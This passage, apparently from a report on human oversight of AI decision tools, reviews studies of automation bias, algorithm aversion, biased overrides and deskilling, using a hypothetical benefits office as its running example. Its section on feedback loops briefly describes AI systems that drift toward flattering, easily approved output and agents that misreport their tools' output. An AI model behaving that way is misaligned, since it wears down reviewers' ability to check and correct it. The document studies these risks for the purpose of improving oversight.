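Suppose the benefits tool displays "annual income 26,000 ÷ 26 fortnights = 1,000 a fortnight". A caseworker who knows that entitlement depends on actual fortnightly income can see the fault in seconds. If the tool instead displays "claimants with similar records often have undeclared income", she has to open the file and do the whole calculation to find out whether this claimant does, and the explanation gives her a reason to skip that check.

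In medical trials, explanations often fail to protect people from bad AI advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not undo the harm. Umerenkov and colleagues found that explanations made physicians agree more with the diagnoses they saw, even though the explanations themselves contained errors. A meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that explanations had no significant effect on how well people and AI performed together.

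Citations might be safer, since a reader can look them up. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answer 16 questions alone, then see an answer from CORA, a language model that retrieves and cites medical sources. The physicians judged whether each source supported CORA's answer and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

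The table covers the cases in which exactly one of the two, physician or CORA, was right at first.

| First answers | What the physician should do | At least one source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right | Adopt CORA's answer | 93 of 121 did (77%) | 17 of 50 did (34%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong | Keep the first answer | 8 of 23 did (35%) | 23 of 25 did (92%) |

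Citations that seemed to support CORA's answer made physicians more willing to accept it, whether it was right or wrong. When no source seemed to support the answer, physicians rejected nearly all the wrong answers but also two-thirds of the right ones.

The physicians had good reason to use the citations. On questions that three of them had rated, CORA was right 93% of the time when most raters saw support in at least one source, and 66% of the time otherwise. Problems arose when a source seemed to support a wrong answer. However, only 48 decisions tested resistance to wrong advice, and the citations were not randomly assigned. Physicians who already found CORA's answer persuasive may have been more likely to see support for it in the sources.

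Average accuracy can hide such opposite effects. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, an experiment in *npj Digital Medicine*, 101 US radiologists each wrote diagnoses for 20 real cases, and the researchers compared how different formats of explanation affected accuracy. An operator who chooses a format by its average accuracy should also compare how reviewers perform when the advice is wrong. A format with higher average accuracy could still be the worse choice if its rare failures put people into debt.

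At one minute each, reading the explanations would also take 167 of the office's 1,000 hours a month. To justify that time, the office should have the tool show dated payslips and its own arithmetic, both of which a caseworker can check, and leave out any general argument for the result.

### Judging before seeing the advice

A reviewer who works out her own answer first has to look at the evidence before the tool's figure can anchor her. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos applied this idea to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They found that measures of this kind, which they called cognitive forcing functions, can reduce over-reliance.

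A more recent experiment is less encouraging. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (2026), Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues asked 48 participants to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half, chosen at random, saw the AI's recommendation before they answered. The other half answered first, then saw the recommendation and could revise their answer.

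All of them had read that the AI was 96% accurate in validation. But the researchers lowered its accuracy with each set of ten recordings, from 90% in the first to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. In the last set, the sound and its picture on the screen also came from different recordings, another sign that something had broken.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The AI was always wrong in the last block and there were only two possible answers, so participants must have ended up agreeing with it on 42% of those recordings. The group that answered first agreed with it on 48% and the other group on 35%, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

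Few participants noticed the decline. Afterwards, six of the 48 mentioned that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 did so when the researchers asked directly about changes.

The answers participants gave before seeing the advice did not become significantly less accurate as the AI got worse. They had the information they needed but disregarded it when they revised their answers. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised accuracy led participants to doubt themselves instead of the AI.

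A short calculation shows why that is a natural mistake. Suppose a physician is right 80% of the time, believes the AI is right 96% of the time, and assumes that their errors are independent. When they disagree, the chance that the AI is right is

0.96 × 0.20 / (0.96 × 0.20 + 0.04 × 0.80) = 0.86

Given those beliefs, she should change her answer. If the AI's accuracy has fallen to 50%, the chance is only 20%, and she should keep it. Judging first can show her that she and the AI disagree, but not which of them is wrong.

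The study was small, and 18 of the participants were final-year medical students. Its conditions were also extreme, because the last block combined a useless AI with mismatched pictures, and real tools seldom become useless within 40 cases. The blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness may have affected the results. The two groups performed about equally well overall, so the result is better read as a failure to find a benefit than as proof of harm. A 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* describes, likewise found that doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI's opinion came first or second.

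An office could still use the caseworker's independent answer by having a colleague settle any disagreement with the tool. Suppose caseworkers decide the 1,500 irregular earners' claims without seeing the recommendation and get their usual 5% wrong, while the tool gets 20% wrong. If the caseworkers' errors are independent of the tool's, both will be wrong on 15 claims and they will disagree on about 345. A colleague who spends 40 minutes on each disagreement needs 230 hours and, at the same 5% error rate, gets about 17 wrong. That leaves about 32 wrong decisions a month, compared with 75 if caseworkers decide these claims alone.

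The remaining 770 hours allow 31 minutes for each first decision, so the gain depends on caseworkers doing as well in 31 minutes as in 40. The office doesn't have time to do this for all 10,000 claims, so it needs to know beforehand that irregular earners are the ones to check.

### Why knowing about a bias rarely removes it

Participants in the warning experiments knew that the AI made mistakes. In the third experiment, more than 80% of those with the AI reported noticing errors, and on average they put its error rate at about 20%, close to the actual 17%. They still followed the wrong advice, which is possible because a person can know how often a tool errs without knowing which of its recommendations are wrong.

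Correcting for one's own bias is harder still, because it requires knowing the bias's direction and size in each case. A caseworker who has just read about anchoring may suspect that the tool's figure of 175 has pulled her own estimate down. But she can't tell whether to add 50 or 400 without calculating the claim from the payslips, and then she no longer needs the correction.

People also tend to see bias in others more readily than in themselves. The psychologists Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross named this the bias blind spot in 2002. One explanation is that people judge others by their conduct but themselves by their thoughts, where they find reasons for the decision and no sign of bias. For example, a caseworker who approved 175 remembers that the calculation looked sound.

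Similarly, in the experiments in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people's judgements became more biased as they worked with a biased algorithm, and they underestimated how much it had influenced them. But people are partly aware of this influence. In Vicente and Matute's experiments, participants who made the same errors as the AI more often also reported following it more, with correlations of about 0.5 to 0.6.

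An office can therefore learn something by asking caseworkers how much they rely on the tool, but it shouldn't accept their assurance that they would have made the same decision without it. Managers can misjudge their own bias too, and may send their staff on a course about it while seeing no need to attend themselves.

The remedies below run roughly from the cheapest to the most expensive for the benefits office.

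| Remedy | Mechanism it acts on | Best evidence | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Complacency and automation bias | Clear benefit in one of Vicente and Matute's two tests of a general warning; warned users still did far worse than unaided ones | Seconds; no good advice rejected in an easy task |
| AI-literacy training | Exaggerated trust in the tool | Faulty advice still misled physicians after 20 hours; no untrained group for comparison | 10 to 20 hours per reviewer |
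| Accuracy figure and traffic light | Attention to doubtful cases | 7.6 points better reasoning (interval 1.4 to 13.9) in the trial by Qazi and colleagues | Running three more models; false alarms when errors are rare |
| Explanations and citations | Ability to check the answer | Higher accuracy with cited answers in the study by Chanda and colleagues, but less resistance to wrong answers that seemed well supported | Reading time; two-thirds of right answers rejected when no source seemed to support them |
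| Judging first | Anchoring and neglect of evidence | Less over-reliance in 2021; no benefit in the heart-sound study by Schlicker and colleagues | Time for a full decision on every case |

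## Overruling the tool

The power to overrule a tool restores control only if people use it well. A caseworker who can correct a wrong recommendation can also overrule a right one, or bring back a prejudice that the designers took care to keep out of the tool. An operator therefore needs to know whether reversals do more good than harm, and which people they help or harm.

### When reversals do more good than harm

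Suppose a tool makes *E* wrong recommendations. If reviewers correct *R* of them and overrule *W* right ones, the office is left with *E* − *R* + *W* wrong decisions. If all mistakes are equally harmful, review helps only when *R* is greater than *W*, so more than half of the reversals must be right.

The caseworkers in the signal-detection example fail this test. Each month they correct 120 of the tool's errors but also reverse 194 of its correct recommendations. Only 38% of their reversals are right, and wrong decisions rise from 300 to 374.

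If mistakes differ in cost, let *k* again be the cost of accepting a wrong recommendation divided by the cost of reversing a right one. Review then reduces the total harm if *kR* > *W*, which is the same as

*R* / (*R* + *W*) > 1 / (1 + *k*)

The table applies this to the same 314 reversals, counting the harm of one wrongful reversal as 1.

| *k* | Share of reversals that must be right | Harm without review | Harm with review |
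|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 150 | 284 |
| 1 | 50% | 300 | 374 |
| 2 | 33% | 600 | 554 |
| 4 | 20% | 1,200 | 914 |
| 10 | 9% | 3,000 | 1,994 |

These caseworkers do more good than harm if *k* exceeds 194/120, or about 1.6. The office should choose *k* before it counts the reversals. Otherwise, a manager who wants to keep or abolish the review can pick the value that supports her position. The office may also need two values, because a wrongful reversal that cuts a correct payment can leave a claimant unable to pay her rent, while one that pays too much mostly costs the office money.

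A total can also hide where the good reversals are. All 300 of the tool's errors concern the 1,500 irregular earners. If caseworkers reverse 2% of right recommendations in both groups, their reversals divide like this:

| Claimants | Right reversals | Wrongful reversals | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular earners | 120 | 24 | 83% |
| Steady earners | 0 | 170 | 0% |

The same caseworkers would leave 204 wrong decisions instead of 374 if they overruled the tool only on irregular earners' claims.

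### Losing faith in a tool after one mistake

People who overrule a tool too often may be showing algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a tool's advice, typically after seeing it make a mistake, even when it performs better than they do. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) demonstrated this in five studies with 2,367 participants.

In the basic version, participants played admissions officers and predicted how well real business students had done compared with their classmates. One group first made 15 practice forecasts and learned the true results, a second saw a statistical model's forecasts with the results, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine a bonus of up to $10.

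The model forecast more accurately than people in every study. People's average error was 15–29% larger than the model's when they predicted students' success, and 90–97% larger when they ranked American states by airline passengers. Yet in all four studies that varied whether participants first saw the model's forecasts, those who saw them were less likely to bet on the model. Of the participants who saw both human and model forecasts, 83% saw the model do better. Even they bet on it less often than people who had never seen it forecast, although in one of the four studies that difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.11).

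Watching a person make mistakes did not significantly reduce participants' willingness to bet on the human forecasts, even though the human mistakes were larger than the tool's.

It was reasonable for participants to lose some confidence in a model whose predictions of students' rank were off by more than 20 percentiles on average, but a mistake to prefer a forecaster who was even less accurate. Participants had to choose one forecaster for the whole bonus round, whereas a caseworker can accept the tool's answer on one claim and reject it on the next. The experiments therefore show that people abandon a better forecaster, but they don't measure how often reviewers reverse individual recommendations.

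A later paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), reported three studies in which people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. Allowing only small changes suits a sales forecast, where most errors are moderate and a small change can't do much damage. It suits the benefits office less well, because a limit that prevents large mistaken changes also prevents large corrections. If a caseworker could move the tool's figure by at most 25, the woman who is entitled to 600 a fortnight would get 200 instead of 175.

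Aversion to algorithms is not universal, and *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) argues that people often prefer algorithmic judgement to human judgement. The evidence it describes is mixed. People relied on friends more than on recommender systems for books, films and jokes, and people imagining themselves as patients followed a doctor's advice more often than a computer's. But on logic problems, participants were more inclined to agree with an argument when they thought it came from a computer.

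More recent results are also mixed. The Greek teachers studied by Goulas and colleagues deferred more to a harsh mark when they believed an algorithm had set it. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) cites an experiment by Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux in which recruiters trusted recommendations from human experts more than those from an AI. In the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, people underused a good AI mainly because they overrated their own information, and distrust of the AI played almost no part. An office that wants fewer bad reversals may therefore gain more by showing caseworkers their own error rates than by praising the tool.

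Lawmakers have paid more attention to the opposite mistake, relying too much on the tool. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act names no other cognitive bias, such as algorithm aversion.

### Tutors who overruled good advice

Expertise can make a reviewer's reversals more frequent without making them better. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people from an online panel to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. Everyone first read guidelines that defined effective praise as specific and crediting effort over talent.

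Each participant judged 20 responses without help and 20 in each of four conditions with advice from GPT-4, a language model. The researchers chose the cases so that the AI was right on 16 of every 20. The table uses the condition in which participants saw only the AI's verdict, with no explanation. The table's first three rows follow from the error rates Chen and colleagues report.

| Average per 20 cases | Trained tutors | Online panel |
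|---|---|---|
| AI's 4 wrong verdicts corrected | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| AI's 16 right verdicts rejected | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| Share of rejections that were right | 29% | 31% |
| Correct judgements overall | 70.3% | 74.2% |

Both groups fail the more-than-half test. Copying the AI every time would have produced a score of 80%. The tutors were no worse than the panel at telling good advice from bad, since sensitivity calculated from these averages was about 0.4 in both groups, which is very low. The tutors did worse because they disagreed with the AI more often, on 4.7 cases in 20 compared with 3.1 for the panel.

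Written explanations made people reject fewer right verdicts and accept more wrong ones, without a significant change in accuracy.

The tutors were not very experienced. Their average age was 22, compared with 39 for the online panel. The overall gap between the groups in the table could be due to chance (*p* = 0.097), though the tutors' higher rate of rejecting right verdicts probably is not (*p* = 0.02). Two experienced tutors chose the "right" answers, and a researcher decided when they disagreed, so some of the participating tutors' mistakes may have been defensible opinions about praise.

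### Following advice that fits a stereotype

A reviewer can also overrule the tool at a sensible rate but do so for the wrong people. In selective adherence, reviewers follow advice when it fits what they already believe about a person or group and ignore it otherwise. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for this in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023).

Participants in their first experiment received a prediction about a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. They were no more inclined to follow it when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert, so the experiment found no automation bias. A second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Again, it made no significant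 difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert.

Advice that fits a stereotype can thus let people attribute a prejudiced decision to a respectable source, whether that source is a human or a machine. In the benefits office, suppose that the tool's 300 wrong recommendations would all underpay the claimant, and that half concern people born in the country and half people born abroad. If caseworkers correct 50% of the errors in the first group and 30% in the second, they correct 120 in all, as before, but leave 75 native-born claimants underpaid, compared with 105 born abroad. An audit of the tool alone would miss this disparity, because the tool treated the two groups alike.

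*‘Just like I thought’* describes an experiment in which Dutch police officers used a mock crime prediction system. They trusted and followed its recommendations when these matched their professional intuition, and explanations didn't change their trust. Their reliance on intuition isn't necessarily prejudice, since an officer who rejects a bad recommendation because she knows the neighbourhood is doing what the operator wants. But local knowledge and a stereotype can feel the same to the person relying on them, so the operator has to compare the officer's decisions with outcomes.

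Records from American courts show similar patterns outside the laboratory. In 2011, Kentucky began requiring judges to consult a risk score when setting bail, and made release without money bail the default for low- and moderate-risk defendants. In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), the economist Alex Albright found that judges were more likely to override that default for moderate-risk Black defendants than for similar White defendants. Judges in counties with more White residents also followed the default more often, which widened the racial gap across the state. The data can't rule out that judges saw relevant facts missing from the records.

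Some overrides reflect a different goal from the tool's. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2019), Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied risk scores in felony sentencing in Virginia. The scores influenced sentences, but there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell. One reason was that judges were lenient to young defendants, who tend to have high scores, in keeping with a long tradition of treating youth as a reason for mercy. Many of these overrides were mistakes if the aim was only to reduce reoffending, but they may have been right by the judges' own standards of a just sentence.

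### Hiring and lending under human oversight

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran the largest experiment on whether professionals prevent a tool from discriminating, which Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. The experiment began with 528 people in Italy and Germany who acted as applicants. Each added up numbers for five minutes, as a test of work performance, and decided how much of a loan to repay. The researchers used the results to train a "generic" AI, which used gender and nationality, and a "fair" one, which did not. The generic AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

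In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. They earned more if an applicant they chose did well. The participants were randomly assigned to decide alone (460), with the fair AI (474) or with the generic AI (477). The interface showed how much each characteristic counted in the AI's recommendation, and participants read that relying on the generic AI could lead them to discriminate.

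The professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one, and their oversight did not stop the generic AI from discriminating. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, and both Germans and Italians had said beforehand that they preferred applicants from their own country. Having an AI did not change how much the professionals' choices reflected their own preferences.

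The warning did not make the professionals more sceptical of the discriminatory AI, and a fair AI did not stop them from acting on a preference for compatriots. Changing what went into the tool did more for women than asking a person to oversee it. The fair AI was less accurate in the researchers' own tests, at about 85% compared with 91–92%, but they had no separate test data, so both figures may be too high.

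Later interviews and workshops with 13 of the professionals suggest a reason for their passivity. When their own view of fairness conflicted with their company's interests, they put the company first. They also asked for better guidance on when to override the AI.

The evidence from a real recruitment service is more encouraging. Kaya and Bogers examined 58,765 vacancies that Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, handled between April 2023 and July 2025. For each vacancy, an AI gave recruiters a list of recommended candidates, which they could consider or skip before searching the database themselves. The researchers compared how often suitable women and suitable men made it onto the lists.

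Recruiters working alone produced lists that were fairer to both sexes than the AI's. Recruiters who considered the AI's list first and then searched for more candidates produced the fairest lists. However, recruiters chose when to use the recommendations, partly based on how difficult a vacancy seemed, so differences between vacancies may explain some of these results. The measure also covers only who was contacted, because Jobindex does not know who got the job.

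Differences in design may help explain why the two studies disagree. Jobindex hid candidates' names, photos, ages and genders from its recruiters, while the Joint Research Centre displayed gender and nationality beside every applicant. The Danish recruiters could also add people the AI had missed, whereas the professionals in the Centre's experiment could only choose between two candidates. Nobody has tested which of these differences matters, but it would take a benefits office very little effort to hide a claimant's name and nationality from a caseworker who doesn't need them.

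### Facts that only a person can supply

These results could support abolishing overrides. Walter (2023) takes a step in that direction in a policy brief for the German research institute ZEW. The brief recommends testing human oversight and argues that nobody should rely on it if it fails to prevent harm or makes things worse.

The best argument for keeping overrides is that a person may know something missing from the tool's data. Paul Meehl, whose comparison of clinicians with formulas favoured the formulas, gave the standard example. A formula may correctly predict that a man goes to the cinema every week, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. Similarly, the woman whose wages the benefits tool averaged knows that her job has ended, and a caseworker can confirm this with one call to the employer.

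Meehl worried that people see "broken legs" everywhere, treating too many cases as exceptions to a formula. A fact justifies overruling the tool if it is missing from the tool's data, someone can verify it and it changes the answer under the rules. A caseworker's impression that a claimant seemed evasive is also missing from the data, but it doesn't justify a reversal because nobody can verify it and it changes nothing under the rules. HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, considers human judgement indispensable in lending, particularly in ambiguous cases. Prejudice is also hardest to distinguish from judgement in ambiguous cases, so they need better records than clear ones.

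Fairness is also a reason for discretion, separate from accuracy. An office that cuts someone's income owes that person a hearing before somebody who can change the decision. *Better together*, an article on the AI Act, links human oversight to a broad sense of fairness that includes accountability and empathy as well as non-discrimination. At a proper hearing, even a claimant who loses can correct the record and learn the reason for the decision, whereas Robodebt's recipients had to disprove debts that nobody had checked.

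An office can offer hearings without letting caseworkers reverse any recommendation they dislike. If its reviewers fail the test, it could end routine reversals for steady earners and still let every claimant ask for a person to look at new evidence.

### Recording and checking reversals

The benefits office can make its caseworkers' reversals easier to judge in three steps:

1. The caseworker states the ground for each reversal. Either the tool lacked a fact, it had a fact wrong, or it misapplied a rule.
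2. She records the fact and where it came from, such as "employment ended 14 March, employer's letter".
3. Every few months, someone else compares reversals with later outcomes, separately for each group of claimants and for reversals that raised and lowered payments.

Recording 314 reversals a month at three minutes each takes about 16 hours. The main risk is that caseworkers who must justify every reversal but no acceptances will stop making reversals, even correct ones. The office can reduce that risk by asking for the same kind of note on a random sample of acceptances.

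Data on later outcomes must come from full checks of earnings records on a random sample. Appeals are a poor substitute, because people who understand the system are more likely to appeal and hardly anyone appeals against an overpayment. Courts have a harder problem, because they never learn what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

Suppose the office checks 50 reversals that lowered a payment to a native-born claimant and 50 that lowered a payment to someone born abroad. It finds that 30 of the first group (60%) and 15 of the second (30%) were right. The gap of 30 percentage points has a margin of error of about 19, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Caseworkers are apparently cutting payments to people born abroad on weaker evidence.

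This comparison, which economists call an outcome test, isn't conclusive. If claims from people born abroad included more borderline cases, caseworkers who applied the same standard to everyone could still be right less often about those claims. The facts recorded in the files help to settle whether the standard was the same. If caseworkers cited employers' letters for native-born claimants and "inconsistent account" for the others, the office has found a double standard.

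The office also has to check accepted recommendations, because selective adherence shows in the errors that caseworkers leave uncorrected too. In the example with 75 and 105 underpaid claimants, every reversal was right, so only a sample of accepted recommendations would reveal the difference.

No experiment has yet tested whether these records improve reversals. They also depend on the office knowing the right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier observe that the unbiased true outcome is difficult or even impossible to identify for many oversight decisions. For instance, the provider and the employer may define fairness differently when judging a shortlist of job applicants. A benefits office can establish a fortnight's income more easily, so it has less excuse for not checking.

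## Keeping skill and independent judgement in long use

Most experiments on reviewers last no more than a few hours, but a caseworker may use the same tool for years. Over that time she may forget how to work out a claimant's income herself. She may also start to repeat the tool's mistakes when she decides a claim without it.

### The hard cases that remain

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described the problem of keeping skill in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, including taking over when something goes wrong. An experienced operator can bring a plant to a new level of output with a few well-timed adjustments, while a novice overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. A former expert who has spent a long time only watching may perform like a novice, yet usually has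 to take over when the plant is behaving abnormally and controlling it takes extra skill.

Knowledge fades as well, since people find it easiest to recall what they use often. Bainbridge argued that operators learn how a process behaves only by controlling it and seeing the results. Classroom teaching without practice leaves them with facts they barely understand and soon forget. She also warned that the operators of her day relied on skills they had learned before automation, which later recruits could not be expected to have. An operator who calls a supervisor gets no help if the supervisor is also out of practice.

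In the benefits office, the hard cases are claimants with irregular earnings. A caseworker who has calculated hundreds of incomes fortnight by fortnight will probably recognise an averaged wage. A colleague who joined after the tool arrived may never have done the calculation. Speed matters less than in a cockpit, because a claim can wait while someone looks up the rule, but the caseworker has to suspect an error first.

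### Detection rates in four Polish clinics

Bainbridge argued from earlier studies and industrial experience, and did not measure how fast people lose a skill. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) tried to measure skill loss among doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A standard measure of these doctors' performance is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

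In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced an AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen during colonoscopies. The date of an examination determined whether the AI was on, so the doctors still did some examinations without it. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the AI arrived, they found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 unaided examinations. After it arrived, they found adenomas in 22.4% of 648 unaided examinations, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

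The study had no comparison clinics without AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the fall. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which left the clinics with more capacity for patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The additional patients may have had fewer adenomas, or busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel.

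The later patients were also slightly younger, but this explains little of the fall in adenoma detection. The doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger ones. The older group's share would have had to shrink by 29 percentage points for age alone to explain the fall, but the median age only dropped from 62 to 59. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. They could not adjust for unrecorded differences between patients, and they did not know why more than a third of the patients had come for an examination.

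Even if the AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues argued that other trends over time were unlikely to explain the fall, because the skills of such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in a few months. The same reasoning makes it unlikely that the doctors forgot what an adenoma looks like. The researchers suggest that doctors who regularly use AI become less motivated and less focused without it. That would be closer to complacency than to deskilling, and might be easier to reverse.

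### A Norwegian trial that found no lasting loss

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on 5,013 colonoscopies that 13 doctors in Norway did before they had an AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

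| Doctors' experience at the start | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 1,000 colonoscopies (7 doctors) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| More than 1,000 (6 doctors) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither group's detection rate differed significantly from its rate before the AI was introduced.

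The two studies may both be right. When the researchers measured their unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, but the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once the AI is removed. A caseworker who reviews recommendations most days and decides an occasional claim alone is in the same position as the Polish doctors.

The Norwegian trial also can't rule out a sizeable loss. For the experienced doctors, the 95% interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, almost as large as the fall in the Polish study. The less experienced doctors had, on average, about 17 more months of practice by the last phase, which could have hidden a loss. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in that phase. Pedersen and colleagues see a similar problem in a three-year study by Okumura et al., in which unaided detection did not decline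 after AI was introduced.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, treats the Polish finding as a signal from a single study that does not establish the effect's size or duration. The review's nine main studies do not include the Norwegian trial, which is another reason for caution. An office should therefore check its own staff for deskilling before assuming or dismissing the problem.

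### Learning the tool's mistakes

A caseworker can keep her skills and still judge badly if she has learned something false from the tool. In 2023 Vicente and Matute reported that people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after they lost access to it. In the third of their later experiments on warnings, participants who had not been warned did the same.

Bias can also grow as it passes back and forth between people and software. In the feedback-loop experiments described earlier, Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot trained the algorithm on human judgements that leaned slightly one way, and it exaggerated the lean before people worked with it. The experiments used short laboratory tasks, so they can't show whether an error people picked up from the algorithm would fade over a month of unaided work.

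Feedback failed to correct such errors in two experiments reported in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026). The analysis included 105 doctors in the first experiment and 118 in the second, all recruited online. Each doctor saw 60 imaginary patients with the same disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The doctor decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

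The labels had no bearing on recovery. In the first experiment, 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, the drug was useless, and 70% recovered with or without it. At the end, the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the recovery rates with and without the drug.

| Experiment | AI's label | Patients given the drug | Doctors' average rating | Correct rating |
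|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Highly sensitive | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| 1 | Less sensitive | 56% | 51 | 50 |
| 2 | Highly sensitive | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| 2 | Less sensitive | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

Part of the problem was that the doctors' choices limited what they could learn. In the first experiment, the average doctor left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few for a useful comparison. But in the second, the average doctor treated 11 of the 30 "less sensitive" patients and left 19 untreated. About 70% of patients recovered whether or not they were treated, yet the doctors still rated the drug at 47.

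Vinas and colleagues didn't test a group that saw patients without labels, or with labels from a human expert, so their experiments don't show that an AI's labels are harder to unlearn than a colleague's. Even without AI, people overrate useless treatments when most patients get better anyway. The doctors also had no patient histories, which they would normally use to judge whether a label made sense. But they received immediate feedback on every case, far more than a caseworker gets.

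The same mistake could easily happen in the benefits office. Suppose the tool flags 1,000 claimants as likely to under-report their income and leaves another 1,000 unflagged, and 10% of the claims in each group contain a mistake. Caseworkers check 800 flagged claims and 200 unflagged ones, and find 80 mistakes in the first group and 20 in the second. Anyone who remembers only the number of mistakes will conclude that the flags work. If caseworkers choose which claims to check at random within each group, the office can correct this impression by reporting the share of checked claims that contain a mistake, which is 10% in both groups.

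### When approvals become training data

If the office retrains its tool on caseworkers' decisions, their weaknesses can affect the tool as well. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe such a loop for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks of many steps and ask a user to approve some of them:

1. Long use of the agent leaves people tired and less able to check its work.
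2. They approve output that they would once have questioned.
3. The developer counts their approvals as success.
4. Retraining favours output that is easy to approve, such as confident summaries and oversimplified plans.
5. This output gives people less reason to think critically, so their checking gets worse.

This can happen without the developer intending it, as long as the system's training rewards approval and people approve things they haven't examined. Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential", and the evidence for its links varies.

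| Link | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Long use weakens checking | Measured, with mixed results |
| Weaker checking lets more errors through | Measured in short experiments |
| Developers count approval as success | Documented for some products, including ChatGPT |
| Retraining favours output that is easy to approve | Measured for flattering answers from chatbots; conjecture for agents' plans |
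| Easily approved output weakens checking further | Conjecture over months of use; experiments show only that flattery raises trust in the short term |

In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) reports from his own research that systems that gave people direct answers, without helping them deliberate, were associated with greater reliance over time. When the systems later gave wrong guidance, people were less able to detect even obvious errors. The article is an opinion piece without figures, so it doesn't show how large the effect was.

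Nobody has shown the whole loop at work. To do so, researchers would have to follow the same reviewers and system through several rounds of retraining and compare them with a system trained on independently checked decisions.

### Whether people will adapt

Mitchell and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that people will learn to supervise AI agents as they learned not to trust every search result. First, users have to authorise an agent's actions rather than just evaluate results, and keeping track of a long plan while the agent carries it out is much harder than judging a web page. Second, users increasingly report that their attention and thinking suffer, and an early study recorded reduced brain connectivity in people who used a language model to write essays. Third, agents are changing faster than people can adapt, and some improvements make supervision harder. For example, better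 reasoning can lead an agent to make up tools or misreport their output more often.

The first reply is convincing for agents but less so for the benefits tool, whose recommendations stay on the screen like search results. The second reply is weak, because neither complaints from users nor measurements during a task show what happens after years of practice. The Norwegian trial found no lasting loss, which gives the objection some support.

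But people need feedback to adapt. Someone who follows a bad search result often finds out soon afterwards, when they find the shop closed. A caseworker who approves a wrong recommendation may never hear of it. An office that expects its caseworkers to adjust to the tool has to show them where it was wrong, though this may not be enough. The doctors Vinas and colleagues studied failed to adapt even when they saw every outcome.

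### A falling catch rate in the benefits office

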